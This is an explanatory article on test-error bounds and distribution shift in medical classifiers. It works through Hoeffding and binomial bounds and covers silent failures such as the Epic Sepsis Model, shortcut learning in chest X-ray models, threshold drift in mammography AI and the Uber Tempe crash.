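# Why Reliable Test-Error Bounds Matter When Classifiers Are Used for Diagnosis and Other High-Stakes Decisions Under Distribution Shift

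## What is a test-error bound, and what changes when a classifier moves to new patients?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. In medical imaging, the input is usually a scan, and there are often two classes, disease and no disease. Developers mostly build classifiers by machine learning. They collect past scans, attach a label to each (the answer they treat as correct, for instance from a radiologist's report), and let an algorithm adjust the program until its outputs match the labels.

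A good match on those scans proves little, because a program can memorise them. Developers therefore set some labelled scans aside before training and test the classifier on them afterwards. The share of this held-out test set that the classifier gets wrong, called the error rate, is the usual evidence that the classifier works. A test-error bound uses this result to guarantee, with a stated probability, that the error rate on future patients will not exceed a given ceiling. The guarantee holds only if the future patients resemble the tested ones, and a hospital that buys a classifier from elsewhere often cannot tell whether its own patients do.

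### The example of hospitals A and B

Take an invented case. Hospital A tests a chest X-ray classifier on 5,000 held-out images, one per patient, with these results:

| | Flagged as diseased | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy | 225 | 4,275 | 4,500 |

The classifier misses 50 sick patients and raises 225 false alarms, so it is wrong on 275 of the 5,000 images, or 5.5%. This error rate gives missed illnesses and false alarms equal weight, so doctors usually ask for two more numbers. Sensitivity is the share of sick people the classifier flags (450 of 500, or 90%). Specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag (4,275 of 4,500, or 95%).

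Most classifiers compute a score for each image, and the program flags every image whose score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it is not an error rate. If the scanner at another hospital raised every score by the same amount, more healthy patients would cross the threshold, but the AUROC would stay the same.

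Hospital B now wants to use the same classifier. Hospital A is the source, the setting where developers trained and tested the classifier, and hospital B is the target, the setting where doctors will rely on it.

### From an estimate to a bound

The 5.5% is an estimate of the true error rate, the probability that the classifier errs on a random new patient of the same kind. If hospital A had tested a different 5,000 of its patients, it might well have counted 260 or 290 errors. The true rate can't be observed directly, and an estimate can fall above or below it. An error bound is a number chosen so that the true rate rarely exceeds it.

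Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives such bounds by treating each test image as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability *p*, the true error rate. With *m* images, the observed error rate *p̂* scatters around *p*. The danger is a lucky test set, one in which *p̂* comes out well below *p*. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how often luck of a given size *t* can occur:

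$$\Pr(\hat p \le p - t) \le e^{-2mt^2}$$

To get a bound, choose a failure probability δ, the chance of being wrong that one is prepared to accept. Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for *t*. With δ = 0.05 and *m* = 5,000,

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.017$$

With probability at least 95%, the true error rate is no higher than 7.2%, which is the test error of 5.5% plus a margin of about 1.7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images.

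Hoeffding's inequality is convenient, but its bound is looser than necessary here. It uses the same margin whether the coin is fair or heavily biased, although the number of errors varies much less for a coin that lands on "error" about one time in twenty than for a fair one. A tighter bound comes from computing the probabilities directly with the binomial distribution, which describes counts of coin tosses. If the true error rate were 6%, a test would produce 275 errors or fewer about 7% of the time, so 275 errors do not rule out 6%. At 6.1%, that probability drops to about 4%. The exact binomial bound is the largest error rate at which the probability is still at least 5%, which is roughly 6.1%. The Hoeffding bound of 7.2% is so loose that, at that error rate, a result as good as hospital A's would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. When each prediction is simply right or wrong, *Distribution-Free,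 Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact bound. Hoeffding's formula remains useful for quick calculation, and it also works for graded losses, such as a scheme in which a missed cancer counts more than a false alarm.

The exact bound also works when a classifier makes no errors on the test set. Langford's bound for this case is ln(1/δ)/*m*, or about 3% after 100 correctly classified images at 95% confidence. Many people instead compute a margin from the observed spread of the results, which is zero when there are no errors, so their method implies that the classifier is perfect.

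*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) surveyed the 2023 papers from MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference, and found that over half gave no measure of uncertainty for their results. Among the classification papers that did give one, 12% reported a confidence interval, which is similar to a bound but has both a lower and an upper limit.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure that produced the bound. If a hundred teams each drew their own 5,000 patients from hospital A's population and computed an exact bound, about 95 of the bounds would be at or above the true error rate and about five would be below it. No team could tell from its own data which group its bound was in. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) make the same point about confidence intervals in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain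 the true value, applies only to a series of test sets. The 95% also does not mean that the classifier is right for 95% of patients, or that a particular diagnosis is 95% certain.

The calculation also requires the developers to fix the classifier before they see the test results. If they try twenty versions on the same 5,000 images and keep the best, its 5.5% test error is partly luck. They can allow for this by dividing the failure probability among the twenty versions, which raises the Hoeffding bound from 7.2% to about 7.9%.

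### Same patients, same distribution

Both bounds assume that the test cases and the future cases are independent random draws from the same distribution. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" in the theory and notes that everything else depends on it. The distribution is like an enormous pool of patients, each with an image and a correct label.

Test images from a single hospital may not be independent. The public chest X-ray collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. A classifier that misreads one image of a patient will probably misread the next, so these images give less information about its error rate than the same number of images from different patients would. Hospital A avoided this problem by taking one image per patient.

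The bound does not carry over to hospital B because it assumes that the test images and future patients come from the same distribution, and B's patients come from a different one. B's error rate equals A's error rate plus the gap between them, and the test at A bounds only A's error rate. Testing on 500,000 images instead of 5,000 would shrink the Hoeffding margin from 1.7 percentage points to 0.17, but the gap would be just as large and still unknown.

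The same mistake has been measured in surveys. An error rate is an average over a population, and so is the share of adults who have had a vaccine. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. One survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

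Bradley and colleagues explain the result with an identity in which the error of a survey average is the product of three numbers: the correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated, the square root of (*N* − *n*)/*n*, where *n* people answer out of a population of *N*, and the spread of the answers. For 250,000 responses from about 255 million American adults, the middle factor is about 32. A correlation of only 0.01 then shifts the estimate by about 16 points. They estimate that in April 2021 the survey was less accurate than a random sample of ten people.

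Hospital B is worse off in one respect than someone relying on a survey. Surveying every adult would eliminate sampling error, but hospital A could test the classifier on every patient it will ever have and still not have tested it on any of hospital B's.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between source and target in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. Researchers sort these shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Below, *X* is the image and *Y* is the label.

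In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(*X*), changes, but the chance of each label for a given input, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. Portable scanners, which staff wheel to patients who cannot leave their beds, are a plausible cause, since their images tend to be worse. *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients* reports that pneumonia software raised proportionally more false alarms on portable images than on those from fixed machines, and suggests poor image quality, shallow breaths and awkward positioning as reasons. Suppose that a tenth of hospital A's test images are portable, and that the classifier errs on 19% of those and on 4% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then the familiar 5.5%. If six in ten images at hospital B are portable, and nothing else differs, the error rate there is 13%, far above either bound. Ulichney and Coston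 (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, describe the general case, in which a classifier has a good average error rate but does badly in one region of inputs, and the target has more cases in that region. They also point out that the data available before deployment cannot confirm that P(*Y*|*X*) is stable, since that would take labels from the target.

In label shift, the share of each class, P(*Y*), changes, but the distribution of cases within each class, P(*X*|*Y*), stays the same. A screening population is the standard cause. Hospital A's patients mostly had a reason to be X-rayed, and 10% were sick. If hospital B invites healthy adults for check-ups, perhaps 1% are. Sensitivity and specificity are each measured within a single class, so under a pure label shift they stay at 90% and 95%. The overall error rate at B is then 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 5%, or about 5.05%, slightly better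 than at A. It stays between 5% and 10% at any prevalence. But the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are actually sick, falls sharply.

In concept shift, P(*Y*|*X*) changes, so the same input has a different chance of each label. This happens when doctors redefine a disease. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give the example of sepsis in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. The official criteria for sepsis changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so a different set of patients counted as having it. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe kind of shift.

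The definition of an abnormality can affect a classifier's measured sensitivity. In a Korean study, *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran one commercial classifier on the X-rays of 5,887 people who had also had a CT scan, a more detailed three-dimensional image. When they used the CT scan to decide who had an abnormality, 10.5% of people had one, and the classifier's sensitivity was 69.6%. When they also required at least one of three radiologists to see the abnormality on the X-ray, 6.9% had one, and sensitivity was 82.7%. The images and outputs were identical in both calculations, so software that monitors only incoming images would have had no change to detect. The shift detector that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) built in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe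 deployment of medical imaging AI* works without labels and distinguishes changes in prevalence, changes in the images and mixtures of the two, but it has no category for concept shift.

### Why real moves mix them

Patients, scanners and record-keeping do not vary independently between hospitals. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, Indiana University's network and the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images were of outpatients. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.0% in Indiana and 1.2% at the NIH. Part of that difference was real illness, and part arose because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports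 counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites. A move from Indiana to Mount Sinai therefore changes the scanner, the prevalence and the working definition of the disease at once. The scanner and the prevalence change together because sicker patients are the ones who need portable scanners.

Pure label shift is probably the rarest of the three. Introductory texts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treat sensitivity and specificity as stable when prevalence changes, though they acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes how a test typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity when it moves to a population with less disease. One reason is that hospital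 patients tend to have more advanced disease, while screening finds milder and earlier disease, which looks different on an X-ray. P(*X*|*Y*) therefore changes along with P(*Y*).

Recent data from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria loosely fit this picture. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested one product at the same fixed threshold in all four. For fluid around the lungs, prevalence ranged from 4.3% to 32.9%, sensitivity from 69% to 91% and specificity from 81% to 95%. If only prevalence had differed between hospitals (a pure label shift), sensitivity and specificity would have stayed roughly constant. But one hospital had only 13 positive cases, so some of the spread in sensitivity may be chance, and the study could not separate the effect of scanners from that of patients or local workflow.

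A mixed shift can also occur over time within a single hospital. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied models that predict deaths in one American hospital from records spanning 2008 to 2019. The data changed most when the hospital adopted a new edition of the international disease codes, and the models performed worse across that change.

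Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare such joint shifts are "more common than not", and they use an invented case to show the danger of assuming only one kind. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs differ, assume covariate shift, and apply the standard remedy of giving more weight to patients from the first hospital who resemble those at the second. Performance barely improves, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment. The same patient produces different readings at each, and the relation between readings and sepsis has changed as well. Recalibrating the measurements would have solved the problem.

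## Where have classifiers failed without anyone noticing?

Butler and colleagues described a hypothetical failing sepsis model, but hundreds of American hospitals have used a real one that did much worse in an outside test than its developer's figures suggested. It is among the best-documented examples of a silent failure, a rise in error that gives the classifier's users no warning. Failures are normally silent because a classifier keeps producing scores in the usual format, whatever patients it is used on.

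### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model computes a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches the hospital's threshold. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

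Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. With the threshold at 6, which is within the range Epic recommended, the counts come out as follows:

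| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Much of the argument that followed was about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had trained the model on cases billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals, and that it had dated the onset of each case to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and left out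 scores computed after a clinician had intervened.

The timing matters because version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the case can then look like a correct prediction even though the doctor learned nothing from it. A later Michigan study fits this explanation. The model struggled to tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment had begun, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

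Singh said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, not that Epic's analysis was wrong. He also said that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects different labels as well as different patients.

Epic's reply, which Jercich reports, was mostly about the threshold. The company said that the researchers had picked a low one, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would give ward doctors fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold can only increase the number of missed cases, which was already 1,709, and it would not change the AUROC. Epic's better point was that the model would probably have caught 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The model had flagged these septic patients, and they had not received timely antibiotics. The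 Michigan team cited the same 183 as evidence of how little the model added, since they were 7% of the sepsis cases, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

The problem came to light because one hospital had researchers who could label tens of thousands of its own records and compare them with the scores. Other hospitals kept installing the model, including Harris Health, a public system in Houston, which switched it on in December 2022, the year after the Michigan results appeared. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). Over a six-hour window, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7%. Among the septic patients who triggered an alert, half did so only after sepsis had set in, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

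Performance also varied from hospital to hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to detect in patients who are already very sick. Performance could also change within a hospital. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though cancelled operations had left the hospitals with fewer patients. The alert counts don't show how many of the extra alerts were false, but they do show that the system staff were using suddenly behaved differently.

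### Version 2, tuned to each hospital

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the health systems, they found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

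| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These results are much better than version 1's. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site on the same patients, and its AUROC roughly matches the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites of its own, so Epic's claim held up on this measure. The thresholds are worrying, though, because a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but fall well short of one at Emory, even though both had tuned the model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and no one could have known this from the alerts that did appear.

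These figures leave out some septic patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who became septic during that time. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

A classifier's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but nurses and doctors see a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 both ways on 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per patient and 0.62 with every prediction counted separately. Wong and colleagues found a smaller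 drop when they counted individual predictions, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within the next four hours. A hospital that sees only the per-patient figure could easily overestimate how informative a single alert is.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital's signature

Sepsis models work from records that doctors create, so doctors' suspicions affect the scores. X-ray images also contain traces of where and how they were taken, and a classifier can use those traces instead of signs of the disease.

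The standard demonstration is the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a neural network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was common, and the NIH, where it was rare. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in Indiana would have flagged 77% of the healthy patients there, compared with 29% in the original test.

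The 0.931 was misleading even before the move. The same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when tested on each hospital separately. The pooled figure could be higher than both because the AUROC compares sick patients with healthy ones, and in the pooled set about 90% of the sick images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the healthy ones came from the NIH. Most comparisons were therefore between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at the NIH, and a network can rank these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, which reached 0.861.

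A second network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left and right. The tokens differed between hospitals, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network also told emergency-department images from inpatient ones without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the visible differences between their images only when they went back and looked.

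To test whether the network exploited these clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on held-out data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the held-out data and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who saw only the held-out results would have chosen the model that did worse in Indiana.

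In the first months of COVID-19, many research groups built data sets with this flaw in its most extreme form. They took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a classifier trained on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and its negative images from the NIH collection. The classifier lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

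To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the image regions that most affected the output. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the picture. Pasting the marker from a positive image into a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. They also checked whether the drop might come from a difference in labels, because the Spanish hospitals had used laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. Counting only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the drop.

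The usual remedy is to test on data from another hospital, but this can miss shortcuts that work at both sites. They also found that the network could infer a patient's sex and position from images at either hospital. If these are linked to infection in both places, a model that relies on them will pass the outside test as well.

Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect specific shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness and contrast. The networks detected these in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. That result covers only the shortcuts the networks were built to detect. One of the three curated collections came from the same Valencian project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images, and their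 network had also learned shortcuts when they trained it on Valencian data.

These X-ray models were used on few patients, if any. Zech and colleagues built theirs for research. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent", though at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for purposes that remain unclear.

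### A software upgrade in breast screening

A classifier can also fail without moving to a new hospital. In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers ran Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on 55,916 past screens from 2016 to 2019. Mia had European regulatory clearance and a threshold that its vendor had set. Its developers had trained and tested it on images from four manufacturers' machines, but nobody had evaluated it on the model of machine that Grampian used.

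Radiologists there had recalled 5.0% of the women for further tests. Mia, at its preset threshold, would have recalled 47.7%. Its AUROC was 0.95, so it still ranked the images very well, but its scores had shifted upwards relative to the threshold.

The vendor then calculated a new threshold from local data, and a second problem appeared. Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on each of four machines, on dates that differed between machines. Image metadata showed that technicians had upgraded each machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8 at that point. The monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. Mia itself had not changed, and the human readers carried on much as before. Separate thresholds for the two software versions brought Mia's overall recall rate down to 13.0%, and it would have caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

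The researchers were working with old images, so no woman was affected. In live use, a tripled recall rate would have been hard to miss, because a monthly count of recalls is enough to show it, without waiting for diagnoses. An upgrade that lowered the scores would have been more dangerous. The program would have missed more cancers while its recall rate fell towards the radiologists' 5%, which would have looked like an improvement. The extra missed cancers would have been hard to notice, because screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred and some missed cancers surface only years later.

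Google's mammography program had a similar problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. Even in that test, it recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine, the same model as in Grampian, and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. The team then ran the program on new patients at two London services, with its output hidden from the radiologists and its thresholds set from data about eight years old. After two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

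Kelly and colleagues were watching for this and raised the thresholds. The recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the second was still more than five points above the human reader's, and the team had aimed for a gap of no more than two. The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. The trial included only 73 cancers, so the team could quickly check only recall rates, which also varied from week to week with the mix of patients.

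Differences in equipment are widespread in the UK. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, published in 2026, covered 498 machines, which is most of those in the national screening programme, and found that software versions, image-processing settings and X-ray doses varied. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI programs, and the effect will depend on the program.

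### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. The label mattered because the software used it to predict her path, which it never predicted correctly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' report as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Herzberg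 was crossing where there was no crosswalk, a case the designers had not planned for, on a road that ordinarily had a few dozen pedestrians a day.

A series of contradictory labels for one object is a sign that a classifier cannot identify it reliably, but the car did not slow down in response. The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

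The misclassification was only part of the cause. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. An operator can't tell from a long run of uneventful driving which situations the software can't handle.

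### Evidence of harm, and how far these cases generalise

Herzberg's death is the only documented injury in the cases above. For the sepsis model, harm to patients is plausible but unproven. A missed alert hurts a patient only if doctors also miss the sepsis or treat it late, and the delay makes the outcome worse. At Michigan, doctors often treated sepsis in time without the model's help. Of the 843 septic patients whom version 1 flagged, about 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. False alarms could harm patients less directly, because staff who find that seven in eight alerts are wrong may start to ignore alerts, including correct ones.

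None of the sepsis studies traced these chains all the way to patient outcomes. Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess how the timing of the alerts affected patients, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths or other outcomes. In the breast-screening studies, the programs did not influence anyone's care. Because hardly anyone was in a position to record an injury, the lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence that the failures were harmless. The section on regulators covers incident reports and device recalls, which are a separate source of evidence.

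The AUROC fell at Michigan and in Indiana, but in Grampian it stayed at 0.95 while the program flagged almost half of all women. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem in Grampian, and one that monitored only the rate of alerts could easily have missed the problems at Michigan and in Indiana. The program itself gave no warning in any of the medical cases. People found the errors by comparing its output with something else, such as diagnoses, the decisions of human readers or last month's recall rate.

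These cases can't show how common silent failure is, because researchers choose which systems to examine and papers reporting large drops in accuracy get more notice than those reporting small ones. Some of the same studies also contain reassuring results. Zech and colleagues found no significant loss in two of their five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate loss. Google's program remained accurate across five screening services with different working practices.

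The selection also hides failures. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients, and if a tool fails at such a hospital, there is no study to show it. Epic told them that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

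## Why should a model know when it does not know?

One response to silent failures is to demand that a classifier, or the people deploying it, know when its error rate is no longer known. The argument goes like this:

1. Distribution shift is normal when hospitals use classifiers.
2. Errors under shift are hard to see, because the output looks the same and the true diagnosis arrives late or never.
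3. People act on the output.
4. Understating the error rate usually costs more than overstating it.
5. So a hospital should use a classifier only where it has a bound on the error rate. Elsewhere, the classifier should defer to a doctor or stay switched off.

Whether the conclusion follows depends partly on what "know" means, since the word covers two different things here.

### Doubtful cases and doubtful settings

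A hospital can know how often the classifier errs across all its patients (setting-level knowledge) without knowing which individual images the classifier is likely to get wrong (case-level knowledge), and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose hospital B labels a random sample of its own X-rays and establishes that the classifier errs on at most 7% of its patients. If the classifier outputs only "disease" or "no disease", doctors know that up to one answer in 14 is wrong, but they cannot tell which ones.

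Now suppose instead that the program marks 100 of every 1,000 images as doubtful, and that the errors fall as follows:

| Per 1,000 images | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 100 doubtful images | 40 | 50 |
| Errors among the other 900 | 15 | 90 |
| Overall error rate | 5.5% | 14% |

The marks are useful at both hospitals. The program is 24 times as likely to be wrong on an image it marks as doubtful as on an unmarked one at A, and five times as likely at B. But it marks a tenth of the images at both, so without knowing the true diagnoses, nobody at B could tell that the overall error rate had more than doubled.

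If a program's stated probabilities were correct for B's patients, they would give the chance of error for each patient, and the average of those chances would be the error rate. But developers check the probabilities on A's patients, and a shift can make them wrong for B's.

### Where the idea comes from

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formalized the idea in *Knows What It Knows*. At each step, a learning program receives an input and must either predict the output to within a margin ε or answer "I don't know", in which case it then observes the output. A run fails if any prediction falls outside the margin, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The definition also limits how many times the program may answer "I don't know", since otherwise it could do so forever.

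Their example is a program looking for the cheapest of three routes. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the program doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13 in total, and finds that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must then cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are. But no combination of the first two stretches gives (0, 0, 1), so a stretch with those features could cost anything. The program answers "I don't know" for that stretch, tries the top route, which contains it, and finds that this route costs only 12. An ordinary learning program might pick weights that fit the data so far, such as 1 for every feature. It would then predict a cost of 14 for the top route and always take the middle one.

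This guarantee holds under covariate shift because it applies to any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary. It would be hard to use in a hospital, though, because someone has to supply the true answer after every "I don't know". The rule linking inputs to outputs must also belong to a family that the developers specified in advance, and it must stay fixed, which excludes concept shift.

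A program that is allowed no mistakes can also need to abstain many times. One example is learning a rule that is true only when certain items on a list of *n* yes-or-no items all hold. According to Li and colleagues, a program that is allowed mistakes can learn the rule with at most *n* + 1 of them, but a program that is allowed none could need a number of abstentions that grows like 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>. For 40 items, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) explored letting a program make some mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions.

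*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, gives the example of a classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for a human to inspect. It calls for "statistical assurances" about how often such failures will happen, and proposes designing models that can estimate bounds on their own performance on new data. It also warns that methods that assume covariate shift can themselves fail silently when that assumption is wrong.

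In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) were mainly concerned with individual patients. They argued that medical software should be able to answer "I don't know", just as a doctor with an unusual case asks a colleague for a second opinion. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 could not abstain. Kompa and colleagues also noted that some methods can produce a list of possible diagnoses guaranteed to include the right one for, say, 95% of patients on average, but that in general no method can give that guarantee for each particular patient without assumptions about the data. They compared this to the difference between the average five-year survival rate for a cancer and a forecast for one person.

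Patients seem to want to know when a prediction is uncertain. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) reports that patient groups would generally want to hear how uncertain their own prediction was. One representative considered it "ethically mandatory" to share this with patients who ask.

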